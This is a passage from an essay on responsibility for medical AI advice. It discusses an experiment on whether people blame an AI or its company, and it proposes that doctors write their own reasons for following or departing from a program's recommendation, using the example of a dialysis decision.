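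The public may blame the machine instead of the company. In one experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, researchers led some participants to see more of a mind in an AI, and those participants held the AI more responsible and the company less. The evidence is weak, because the experiment had only about 100 participants and both results barely passed a one-sided statistical test. The possibility is still worrying, because a company could avoid some blame by making its product seem more human. Blaming a program also does not help a patient's family, because the program cannot apologise sincerely, pay compensation or lose its licence.

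Hospitals could require doctors to explain their decisions both when they follow machine advice and when they depart from it. The doctor would record in her own words why dialysis was right for this woman, including how she had interpreted the remark about machines, and the daughter could read the explanation and challenge it. If the doctor could write only that the program had recommended dialysis, she would not be ready to start it.
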